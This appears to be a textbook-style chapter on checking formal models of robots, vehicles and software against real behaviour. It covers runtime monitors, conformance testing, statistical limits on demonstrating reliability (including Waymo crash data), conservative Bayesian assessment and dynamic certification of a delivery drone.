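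The rule needs more care on a real road because this monitor checks only the controllers' commands, not how the cars then move. If the follower's controller commands 0.5 g of braking on a wet road but the car achieves only 0.4 g, the monitor passes the command because it is correct. A collision without an alarm might then be due to the road rather than a faulty control rule. A check on the car's motion, like the one on the water level, would detect the weaker braking. After half a second of braking from 25 metres per second, the car should be travelling at 22.5 metres per second or less, but it would still be travelling at 23.

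### Comparing a robot with everything its model allows

ModelPlex checks one step at a time, whereas conformance testing compares an entire recorded run with all the behaviour the model can produce. Suppose a modelled car brakes at between 0.5 g and 0.7 g from 25 metres per second. One second later, its speed must be between 18.1 and 20.1 metres per second. This range is the model's reachable set at that moment, and a measured speed of 21 metres per second falls outside it. A model is reachset conformant if its reachable set contains every measurement at every moment. If engineers then prove that the reachable set never includes a dangerous state, the proof covers all the behaviour they have measured.

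Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, tried this on two robot arms that strike a wooden board. Contact is hard to model because the forces change abruptly when the arm touches the surface. Their deliberately simple model treats the arm as a mass on a spring with a damper, and adds another spring and damper while the arm touches the board. A program then fits the model to recorded runs and searches for the smallest margins of error that let the reachable set enclose all the data.

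For the first robot, Tang and Althoff built the model from ten runs of two seconds each, five at an impact speed of 0.1 metres per second and five at 0.2. Each run supplied 2,000 measurements. They compared the model with 15 new runs at three speeds between these two, and every measurement fell inside the reachable set. The model failed at 0.25 metres per second. The robot was designed for speeds up to 0.2, and the harder impact tilted its mounting, an effect the model does not represent. When they added a single run at 0.25 to the original ten and refitted the model, it enclosed the measurements at 0.25 and 0.225.

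A similar step extended the model to the second robot, which behaves very differently. With one run from that robot added to the data, the new model enclosed nearly all of the robot's measurements. The exception was a twentieth of a second when the measured height was outside the reachable set by less than 0.2 millimetres.

This is a good example of a test refuting a model and leading to a better one, but the revised model still contains no tilting mounting. It fits because its margins are wider. In the table of fitted values, the margin for the measured contact force grows from about ±154 newtons to ±240. Tang and Althoff use 300 newtons as an example of a safety limit, and wider margins make it harder to prove that an impact stays below such a limit. A model with unlimited margins would fit any data, so no test could refute it, but nobody could prove anything useful about it. Engineers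 who repair a model by widening its margins should therefore report how much the margins grew.

Large margins can also show that a model leaves something out. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) compares six candidate models of a six-jointed robot arm. For the first joint, the simplest model's reachable sets were about fifteen times as large as those of the most detailed model, which included signal delays and the program that estimates the joint's speed. All six models were fitted to enclose the same data, so a pass-or-fail test would not have shown this difference.

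The same paper recommends testing in a loop. Engineers fit a model, use it to design a controller, run the robot with that controller and check whether the new data fall inside the reachable set. If they do not, the engineers add the data and start again. They need to repeat the tests because a new controller can make the robot move in ways that earlier tests never produced. The paper also warns that conformance is enough to transfer safety properties from the model to the real robot, but not stability, which is the property that the robot settles down instead of swinging ever further from its target. When the model was too simple, the design program frequently chose a controller that would have made the real arm unstable.

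### Running a model and a program side by side

If engineers write a model of software as a program, the model can give an exact output for each input instead of a range. Differential testing runs the model and the production code on the same inputs and looks for differences in their outputs. Engineers can't compare a drone with its model this exactly, because they can't subject both to the same gust of wind.

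Amazon used this method for Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what in an application. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team wrote a model in Lean and proved properties of it, such as that one applicable rule forbidding a request overrides any number of rules permitting it. They wrote the product separately in Rust, for speed and because more programmers know the language. The model has 1,673 lines and the production code has 15,693, partly because the model omits the parser, which reads the text of the rules. Every day, the team's tests generate millions of random rules, requests and sets of data. The model typically answers an authorization request in 6 microseconds and the product in 10, so comparing their answers takes little time.

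By the time of the paper, the team had found 25 bugs with these methods. They found four, all in the validator, while developing the model and its proofs. The validator is the component that checks rules for errors before anyone uses them. They found the other 21 by testing. Ten of these were differences between the model and the product, and the other eleven came from property-based testing. This method uses random inputs to check that the product has some general property, such as that printing a rule and reading it back gives the same rule.

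One of the ten differences came from a fault in the model, which rejected "::", a valid internet address. Another arose because the model and the product measured text length in different units. Either unit would have been reasonable, and the team eventually removed the feature because it confused users.

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the tests missed. Three needed an input that the random generators were unlikely to produce. Three involved malformed input, which the generators did not produce systematically. The remaining three were in parts of the product that the tests did not exercise. One of the nine was an error in the model that made the validator run forever on certain inputs. Millions of random tests had missed it, and the team found it when they tried to prove that the validator always finishes.

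A large number of tests can also be less informative than it seems. In a typical run, 35.5% of the conditions that one generator wrote into the rules were just "true" or "false", so they tested very little. The team added another generator, and 9.7% of its conditions were of this kind.

Such comparisons have also benefited products other than Cedar. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) reports that random tests of a company's own software against a formal specification exposed a bug that the ordinary unit tests had missed. The bug appeared on the 188th input.

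### Which part is at fault?

When Cedar's model and code disagree, a person has to decide which one is wrong. A failed physical test has many more possible explanations. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because the prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments and the conditions. If the prediction fails, it follows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. Philosophers call this Duhem's problem.

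When the car's braking measured 0.4 g instead of 0.5 g, the road may have been slippery or the brakes worn. The controller may have commanded too little braking, or the speed sensor may have been wrong and the car may have actually braked at 0.5 g. The test itself could also be at fault, for example if someone ran it on a slope that the model does not include.

Engineers narrow down which assumption failed by checking each one separately. If the brake pressure was normal and the wheels slipped, the road is the most likely cause. If the pressure was low after a correct command, the brakes are probably at fault. If satellite positioning shows that the car slowed at 0.5 g, the wheel-speed sensor may be faulty. Each check relies on another instrument that could also be faulty, so the checks can't establish the cause with certainty. But a wet road is a much more plausible explanation than three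 instruments failing together.

Rushby recommends that engineers writing a safety argument state each assumption explicitly and, where possible, build a monitor for it. He warns that the component whose monitor raises the alarm may not be the one with the fault. To find the fault, a diagnostic program can replace parts of a model of the system with faulty versions until the model behaves as the real system did. It usually selects the explanation with the fewest faults.

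The monitor may also be wrong. On 12 May 1997, the display system of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, received a correct reading of a roll rate above 40 degrees per second. Its software treated the reading as implausible and reset the system, which blanked the displays while the pilots were trying to recover from a violent upset. The check contained a small model of how the aircraft could move, and the designers had in effect decided in advance that any conflict with that model would be an error in the data.

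Some assumptions cannot be monitored directly. On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, made a series of wild movements because its autopilot was responding to essentially random data. The unit that supplied the data had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, but its restart procedure assumed at most one. Rushby points out that monitoring this assumption would have required recognising faulty accelerometers, which is not always feasible.

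In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) address a related problem, which is that sensors often don't measure the quantities that determine whether a model is accurate. Their monitors check the model indirectly, using quantities that sensors can measure. One of their examples is wheel slip, which makes the effect of a command differ from the command. A car with no friction sensor can still compare the braking it commanded with the change in its speed. If the difference is larger than the model allows, the monitor raises an alarm. The alarm doesn't show whether the cause is ice or worn brakes, however, so indirect monitoring detects more faults but explains them less precisely.

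### What agreement cannot reveal

Comparing a model with a system cannot reveal an error that both contain. Rushby gives an example from computer security, where some tools derive a model of a program's normal behaviour from its code and raise an alarm when the running program departs from it. These tools can detect a virus, because it changes the program, but not a bug in the original code, because the model includes the bug too. Rushby suggests deriving the model from the program's behaviour in thorough tests instead, although the tool will then also raise alarms in harmless situations that the tests did not cover. The simulations by Strauss and Mitsch also cannot reveal an error in the equations used in the proof, because the simulated cars move according to the same equations.

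Tests also cannot reveal a violation of a requirement that nobody wrote down. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. One of the two fuel computers was producing the correct pump commands, but a known fault prevented it from sending them. The backup did not take over because the computers reported that at least one of them had not failed. Rushby traces the incident to faulty requirements and concludes that checking the computers against their detailed requirements would not have detected the problem. A simple check that the pumps ran at least once an hour could have raised an alarm, but only if someone had thought to require it beforehand.

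A model's agreement with test data covers only the conditions that engineers have tried. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) states that engineers can check conformance for the samples they have but cannot prove it in general. Before the run at 0.25 metres per second, Tang and Althoff's first model had matched every measurement, and nothing in those data indicated that the mounting would tilt. To discover this, the engineers would have had to suspect that a harder impact might matter, or test one by chance.

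Even in conditions they have tried, engineers know only what the sensors recorded. A monitor that takes a reading every half second has no data about what happens in between, when a car at 25 metres per second travels 12.5 metres. Mitsch and Platzer's prediction monitor can cover the interval only if engineers assume a limit on how far the real motion departs from the model. Readings can refute this further assumption about the physical world but never prove it.

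## How much testing is enough, and does a proof reduce it?

The amount of testing engineers need depends on how rare a failure they have to rule out. A morning on a test track will show that a formal model is wrong about every hard stop, but a large fleet may drive for years without exposing an error about something that happens once in a billion miles.

Suppose that each trial fails with the same unknown probability *p* and that the trials are independent. The probability that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which for small *p* is very close to e^(−*np*). After *n* successes and no failures, statisticians conventionally reject any value of *p* that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The boundary is where

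e^(−*np*) = 0.05, so *np* = ln 20 ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*

When a system completes *n* trials without a failure, statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on its failure rate. For the two hundred drone landings imagined earlier, the bound is 1.5%. A drone that fails 1% of its landings would still pass that test 13% of the time. The 95% means that a drone with a failure rate above 1.5% would fail at least once in at least 95% of such tests. It is not the probability that this particular drone's failure rate is below 1.5%.

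The formula also works for hours of operation. Authorities want the most critical functions of a passenger aircraft to fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for one machine. Requirements of this kind prompted Littlewood and Strigini to write *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), as they recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They concluded in the 1993 paper that engineers had no way to validate such a requirement for complex software. Combining test results with other evidence helps, but not enough to validate it.

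Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and examined several ways around it. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

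Fixing bugs as engineers find them lowers a program's failure rate, but reaching the target can still take too much testing. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but at ten inputs per second, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing faster than real time helps only if the system rarely receives an input. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the testing would take 1.3 years. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed would save no time.

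Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. This would work very well if the versions failed independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli add that such experiments can show that a model of joint failures is inaccurate, but "never that a model is accurate for ultrareliable software". Likewise, continued testing can show that a formal model is faulty, but not that it is accurate.

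The numbers are smaller for cars. In a 2016 RAND Corporation study, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock started from the American average of 1.09 deaths per hundred million miles. A self-driving car would have to cover 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Less demanding targets are practical to test. An inspection robot that is allowed to fail once in a thousand missions needs about 3,000 missions without a failure.

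### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, nearly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
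| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row implies about three crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 58. Chance can affect so small a count, but even the 95% upper bound on the crash rate, about 0.03 per million miles, is only a seventh of the human rate.

The figure for all injuries includes an adjustment for human crashes not reported to police, which Waymo assumes are 32% of injury crashes. Without this adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower than the human rate. The human rate includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison is with actual traffic rather than with a careful driver.

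*Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that an independent study in July 2026 also found fewer crashes for Waymo, with 1.28 per million miles compared with 4.06 for people, over roughly 50 million miles. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception, but Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there. The two analyses cover different mileages and evidently count different crashes, so both may be right, but the discrepancy is a reason not to assume that an average holds in every city.

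The evidence is strong that, over this whole period and on the surface streets of these cities, Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. For deaths, Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result, and it does not report them separately. The 275 million miles in the RAND calculation are enough only if they include no deaths. With one death, the same test needs about 435 million. The American average also covers every type of road, and Waymo advises against using a national average because crash rates vary so much by place.

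Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes much longer than showing that it is no worse. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take about 5 billion miles to demonstrate a death rate 20% below the human one. At the pace Waymo has reported, over 4 million miles a week, that would take up to 24 years. Much less driving would be enough if the true death rate of Waymo's cars is as far below the human rate as their rate of serious crashes is.

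### How long can a faulty model go unnoticed?

To find a faulty model, engineers need only one clear mismatch between the model and the machine. If a mismatch occurs on average once every *m* miles, the probability of meeting at least one in *n* miles is

1 − e^(−*n*/*m*)

This is 63% when the fleet has driven *m* miles and 95% when it has driven three times as far.

| A mismatch occurs once per | 63% chance, at 1 million miles a week | 95% chance, at 1 million miles a week | 95% chance, at 4 million miles a week |
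|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 1 week | 3 weeks | 5 days |
| 100 million miles | 1.9 years | 5.7 years | 1.4 years |
| 1 billion miles | 19 years | 57 years | 14 years |

Runtime monitors shorten the wait to discover a faulty model if mismatches between the model and the real system are much more frequent than accidents. Suppose a car's brakes deliver less than the assumed deceleration once every million miles, and only one in a thousand of these weak stops happens close behind a car that is braking hard. The fault then causes one crash per billion miles. A fleet that drives a million miles a week and checks every stop will probably find the fault within three weeks, but engineers who study only crashes may wait decades.

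The calculation assumes that someone recognises every mismatch. If the monitor catches only one in ten, all the times in the table are ten times as long. Monitoring also does little to reveal a fault that leaves no trace until the accident itself, such as an object that neither the cameras nor any other sensor detects. For such a fault, the relevant figures are in the table's last row, which gives the wait for the accident.

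### Combining a proof with tests

A proof can reduce the testing if it gives the assessor good reason to expect success before the first trial. Let π be the assessor's initial confidence that the model and its assumptions are right, in which case the system never fails in the way the proof excludes. If they are wrong, each trial fails with probability *q*. By Bayes' theorem, the confidence after *n* clean trials is

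π / (π + (1 − π)(1 − *q*)^*n*)

Suppose π = 90% and there have been 50,000 clean trials. If a wrong model would cause one failure in 10,000 trials, it would be very unlikely to produce this clean record, so confidence rises to 99.9%. If a wrong model would cause only one failure in 10 million trials, a clean record is likely whether the model is right or wrong, so confidence stays at 90.0%. Raising it to 99.9% in that case would take about 47 million clean trials.

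The assessor also needs to know the risk, which depends on how often a wrong model would cause failures. In the example with the rare fault, the chance of failure on the next trial is only about 1 in 100 million, because even a wrong model rarely causes failures. With the more common fault, it is about 1 in 13 million. The risk is highest for a fault between these, just rare enough to go undetected in 50,000 trials. Even for the worst value of *q*, the chance of failure on the next trial is at most about 1 in 1.3 million.

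Without the proof, an assessor who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would put the chance at about 1 in 50,000. The proof therefore reduces the estimated risk by a factor of about 25, if the 90% was justified. But rare faults matter again in a large fleet. Over the next 10 million trials, the fault that occurs once in 10 million would still have a 6% chance of causing at least one failure.

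*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) uses similar reasoning to explain how aircraft certification can work when the testing is obviously insufficient. A new aircraft type might make a thousand flights before approval and a hundred million or more in its lifetime. If the software is fault-free with probability π, the chance that it never fails is at least π, however many flights it makes. Earlier flights without failures improve the prediction for the near future. Certifiers therefore need enough confidence only for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If nothing fails, that experience supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on.

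With π = 90%, the formula gives at least a 97.4% chance that a system with any number of clean flights will complete the same number again without a failure, whatever the failure rate of faulty software might be. An assessor who initially considered every failure rate equally likely would put that chance at about 50%. The support weakens if the fleet grows too fast. For ten times as many flights as the record contains, the guaranteed figure falls to 92.7%.

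Rushby and colleagues offered this as a theory to test, partly by asking certifiers whether they found it plausible. It fits the practice of starting small, though the first passengers rely mostly on the analysis done before approval.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

All these results depend on the assessor's initial beliefs. Bayesian statistics normally requires a distribution that assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few assessors could justify one, and statisticians often choose a distribution because it makes the mathematics easy. When tests produce no failures, that arbitrary choice can determine the answer.

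Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only the beliefs that the evidence supports. It then uses whichever distribution consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable result. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply this method to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Their assessor has confidence θ that the car meets an engineering goal ε, such as a death rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers. The assessor wants to be 95% sure that the rate is below a less ambitious limit *p*, the human rate.

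If no deaths occur, the worst case has only two possibilities. With probability θ, the car only just meets its goal. Otherwise it is only just worse than the limit, because a car that barely misses the limit is the hardest kind of bad car to expose. Bayes' theorem then requires

θe^(−ε*n*) / (θe^(−ε*n*) + (1 − θ)e^(−*pn*)) = 0.95

and solving for the number of miles gives

*n* = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (*p* − ε)

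If the assessor's initial confidence θ is 10%, the car needs to drive 476 million miles without a death. At 50% it needs 273 million, almost the same as the RAND figure, and at 90% it needs 69 million, a quarter of the RAND figure. At 95% it needs none, because the assessor was already 95% sure before the test. The saving in miles comes from the initial confidence, so somebody has to justify that confidence as carefully as they would count the miles.

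Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this confidence on how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of safety faults. They think such confidence is most plausible for a relatively simple safety subsystem that can stop the car without machine learning. Nobody yet has a long record of verified self-driving cars, so the 90% figure is an illustration.

Strong initial beliefs also increase the extra testing needed after a failure. Suppose the limit is 4.12 deaths per billion miles and θ is 90%. By the formula, the car needs to drive about 186 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, Zhao and colleagues calculate that it needs 3.88 billion miles, about twenty times as many. The assessor's initial beliefs allow for a car so safe that a death would be almost impossible. In the worst case, a death is therefore strong evidence that the car is not that safe.

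This method will never support a claim stronger than the engineering goal, no matter how many miles the car drives without incident, because the assessor has given no reason to believe a stronger claim. Being conservative is also difficult. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst distribution for one question, such as the probability of meeting a limit, may be too optimistic for another, such as the expected number of deaths.

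### A component that might be perfect

Some safety systems have two parts, called channels, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers a complex channel A, which will sometimes fail, and a channel B so simple that engineers might get it completely right. The motivating example was the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which had a main channel with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler, hard-wired backup.

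If both channels were complex, an assessor could not multiply their failure probabilities, because a situation that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by using a different probability for B. Let *p*_A be the probability that A fails when the system has to act, and *p*_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it could ever suffer a critical failure. Then

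P(system fails) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B

The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. To be cautious, Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect B always fails when A does. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, so if the probabilities of A failing and of B being imperfect are known, learning whether B is imperfect would not change the probability that A fails on a particular occasion, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

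A proof is good evidence that B is perfect, unless the specification is wrong. Assessors also don't know *p*_A and *p*_B exactly, and a misunderstanding of what the system should do could affect both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term *C* for causes common to both. If *C* is 1 in 100,000, A has a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that B is imperfect, the total is about 2 in 100,000. Improving A and B cannot bring the total below *C*, so the whole argument is limited by mistakes about requirements, which a proof cannot detect.

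The method suits a reactor better than a car, because a reactor can shut down, while a car that stops unnecessarily in a fast lane may cause a crash. Littlewood and Rushby treat unnecessary interventions as a separate risk, which the second channel, B, can increase. If B fails even once during its assessment, that disproves the claim that it is perfect, and they say engineers must replace it entirely.

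Testing is poor evidence of perfection. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) point out in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…* that a long record without failures fits both a perfect program and one that fails extremely rarely. In the worst case, even an infinite number of failure-free tests would not increase confidence in perfection. They propose "quasi-perfection" instead, a failure probability so small that the system will probably never fail in its lifetime. If a reactor needs its protection system a hundred times in fifty years, a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per demand gives about a 99% chance of no failure.

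Assuming quasi-perfection gives a weaker bound, because a quasi-perfect channel can still fail. If engineers define quasi-perfection as 1 in 10,000 and keep the other figures from the example, leaving out *C*, the bound rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 11 in 100,000. A stricter definition weakens the bound less but needs more tests.

Other engineers doubt whether such calculations belong in certification. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a guidance document that gives no advice on predicting software reliability from development data, because the available methods did not inspire confidence. The paper also notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but acknowledges that extremely high reliability is hard to show. These objections apply especially to a figure such as a 1 in 100 chance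 of imperfection, which nobody can measure by running one program. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities.

### When a mile counts for less

The formulas assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same and that the trials are independent. None of these conditions fully holds for self-driving cars.

Software updates are the most obvious problem. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test results support a reliability claim only if they come from the same version of the software. Waymo's figures pool all versions, because dividing the miles by version would leave too few for reliable comparisons. The pooled figures show how safe the service has been over time, with the most recent versions contributing the most miles. A new version could still be worse than the average.

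When two versions of a car are similar, miles driven by the old one can count toward the new one, and Zhao and colleagues calculate how much. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million miles from the earlier example without a death, and the manufacturer then updates it. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no more miles. One who is 99% sure needs the new version to drive about 19 million miles without a death, and one who is 80% sure needs about 170 million. The last figure is more than the original version needed, because the assessor had direct evidence for the original design but only a comparison for the new one.

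After a failure has been fixed, it is more cautious to keep the earlier record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing than to start the count again. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites this result from Littlewood and Wright. Starting again would remove the failure from the evidence on the basis of an untested fix.

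The calculation for updates also applies to a move to another city. Human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's Phoenix benchmark and 6.71 in its San Francisco benchmark, so a mile in Phoenix is not the same test as a mile in San Francisco. Waymo adjusts its comparison for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive, but not for the time of day. None of the cities in the analysis gets much snow. If 5% of a future service's trips were in snow, the existing record would set no useful limit on the crash rate during those trips, however many snow-free miles it contained.

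Correlation between trials can be just as serious. Suppose a drone makes 50,000 clean landings at 100 sites, and the site alone determines whether a landing succeeds. The engineers have then made only 100 independent tests, so the upper bound on the share of bad sites is 3%, rather than the 0.006% that 50,000 independent trials would give. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines what an assessor can claim when trials may be correlated, and finds that consecutive failures require more additional testing than the same number of failures spread out.

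Finally, engineers have to decide which trials were successes. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either allows the car's planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm, and a log that records only "failure" doesn't show which occurred. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor using such a log can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even when trying to be cautious.

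Even a detailed log may not show whether an intervention was needed. If the monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened without it, including how other drivers would have reacted. Their count of successful trials then depends on another model, which may also be faulty.

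## What is dynamic certification?

Waymo's record in Phoenix is evidence about driving there, but it doesn't show how risky driving in snow would be. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2023) proposes writing such limits into the certificate, which would list permitted pairs of use and context, such as delivering parcels in a suburb with good radio coverage. The certifier could later add, narrow or remove pairs.

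Danks helped develop an earlier version for cars. In *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, London and Danks (2018) point out that a performance standard normally assumes a known context. Cruise control can have such a standard because the driver decides whether the road suits it. An autonomous car has to recognise the context itself. London and Danks therefore want regulators to assess an "ensemble", which includes the hardware, the software, and the models and limits that describe where the vehicle should work. A delivery truck that runs only between an airport and a few depots belongs to one ensemble. If its owner starts sending it to any address in the city, it belongs to a different ensemble and needs a new assessment, even if its code hasn't changed.

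### The base model and the three stages

The process starts from a base model with four parts, all of them provisional. The last column applies them to the drone example below.

| Part | What it describes | Drone example |
|---|---|---|
| Modules | The components and what each one does | The drone's movement, the ground robot's movement, the radio link |
| Contexts | Where the system should be able to work | A suburb, or a city with flat roofs |
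| Mappings | Which behaviour counts as success in each context | Fly to the goal while the link is up, land if it drops |
| Variations | Changes in the surroundings that the system should withstand | Random movements by the robot, changes in signal quality |

Early-phase testing takes place in a laboratory or another highly controlled setting. Engineers check that the modules produce the intended mappings and build a model for offline testing. For the drone, they might simulate flights over a grid of locations and look for places where it would get stuck.

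In transitional testing, the system runs under close control in realistic conditions, such as an industrial park with little public traffic. Engineers deliberately put it in difficult situations to find the contexts in which it fails and learn how much the surroundings vary. London and Danks contrast this with putting cars on public roads and recording what happens. They consider a claim such as "two million miles without an accident" relatively uninformative, because it gives no details of the contexts in which the car drove.

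Confirmatory testing begins when the system enters service. Engineers monitor it closely, but the only restrictions on it are those in its certificate. They measure its reliability and look for cases where it works as designed but not as its users want. Such mismatches often appear only once untrained people use the system. Engineers can reduce the monitoring as they learn how it behaves.

If something unexpected happens at any stage, the designers may have to return to an earlier one. *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2024), a later chapter on the same proposal, describes a drone that is first certified to fly in rural areas in daylight. The certifier might add night flights or busier areas if the drone performs well, and can restrict or revoke its permissions if its performance gets worse.

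According to the 2023 article, conventional certification also has stages and feedback loops, but dynamic certification differs in two ways. Its tests explore the system's limits as well as confirming its performance, and its specifications can be partial. The article also recommends starting certification while engineers are still designing the system, when changes cost least.

### A drone and a ground robot

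In the paper's example, a drone and a ground robot deliver parcels in the same area. If the drone loses its radio link, it has to land where it is and stay there until the link returns. The danger is that the drone and the robot end up in the same place. The drone's designer doesn't control the robot and so assumes that it moves at random.

The model is a type of Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP resembles the transition systems described earlier, except that when the drone chooses an action, the model gives the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule that specifies an action for every state. In a parametric MDP, some probabilities are expressions containing unknown quantities, called parameters. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) defines a parametric MDP as a finite set of states, a finite set of actions,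 an initial state, a finite set of parameters, and a function that assigns each possible transition a polynomial in those parameters. Substituting numbers for the parameters produces an ordinary MDP.

The drone example has two parameters. At each step, a flying drone loses its link with probability p₁, and a grounded drone regains it with probability p₂. The requirement is

¬Crash U Goal

where ¬ means "not" and U means "until". There must be no crash until the drone reaches the goal, and it must reach the goal eventually. A drone that never takes off would therefore fail, although it would satisfy the simple landing rule discussed earlier. "Crash" has a narrow meaning here: a landed drone is in the same location as the robot. Landing on a pedestrian would not count.

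A model checker called Storm computes the highest probability with which any policy can meet the requirement. The designer might at first assume that p₁ and p₂ both depend on signal strength and are therefore equal. Under this assumption, the drone succeeds on at least about 93% of missions, whatever the shared value is.

A much smaller model shows why the assumption matters. Suppose the drone has to cross one road that the robot uses. It loses its link over the road with probability p₁ and lands there. At each later step the robot reaches it with probability 0.07, a figure chosen here to reproduce the 93%. If the robot does not arrive, the link returns with probability p₂ and the drone flies on to its goal. Let *h* be the probability that the robot reaches a landed drone before the link returns. Then

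*h* = 0.07 + 0.93(1 − p₂)*h*, so *h* = 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.93p₂)

and the probability of success is 1 − p₁*h*.

| p₁ (losing the link) | p₂ (regaining it) | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 95.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 93.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 93.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 70.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.3% |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 91.0% |
| 0.15 | 0 | 85.0% |

If the two probabilities are equal, the chance of success never falls below 93%, because a drone that often loses its link also regains it quickly. The drone can do much worse if they differ. An engineer could have objected before any flight that assuming equality is physically odd. A weak signal should make the link more likely to drop and less likely to return, so p₁ should be high when p₂ is low.

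The 93% may also depend on knowing the parameters. In the related method of Badings and colleagues, the operator observes conditions such as the weather and can choose a different policy for each set of values. Suppose a drone can take either of two routes, each with its own radio tower, and one of the towers is weak each day. The drone succeeds 99% of the time on the route with the good tower and 70% on the other. An operator who knows which tower is weak can pick the better route each day and succeed 99% of the time, but a drone that always takes the same route succeeds only 70% of the time on days when that route's tower is weak. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) addresses the harder problem of finding a single policy that works across many possible environments.

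### Where testing corrects the model

The designers make the correction when transitional or confirmatory testing shows that p₁ and p₂ differ. They go back to the early phase and compute the probability of success for every combination of the two. They can use the results to set a limit for deployment, such as p₁ no higher than 0.15. The existing design might meet this limit in a suburb but not in a city, where the operator might need a more reliable radio or more signal towers.

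Engineers could discover the difference without any crashes by running test flights with the ground robot switched off. Suppose these flights include 1,000 steps in the air, with 200 lost links, and 4,000 steps on the ground, with 200 reconnections. The estimates are then 0.20 for p₁ and 0.05 for p₂. If the steps are independent, the 95% margins are about 0.025 and 0.007, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. In the small model, these values give a success rate of 88%, and the design would also exceed the limit of 0.15.

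In the small model, limiting p₁ alone does not restore the original 93% success rate. If p₁ is 0.15, that rate also requires p₂ to be at least 0.086. A certificate for this model would have to limit both parameters or allow a lower success rate.

In a city with flat roofs, the drone can wait on a roof until it can cross safely to the next one. Bakirtzis and colleagues report a policy for this context that succeeds whatever the values of p₁ and p₂, so engineers no longer need to test many possible values. However, this seems to hold only if a drone that loses its link between roofs still comes down somewhere the robot won't reach, and if p₂ is above zero, since a drone that never regains its link never delivers its parcel.

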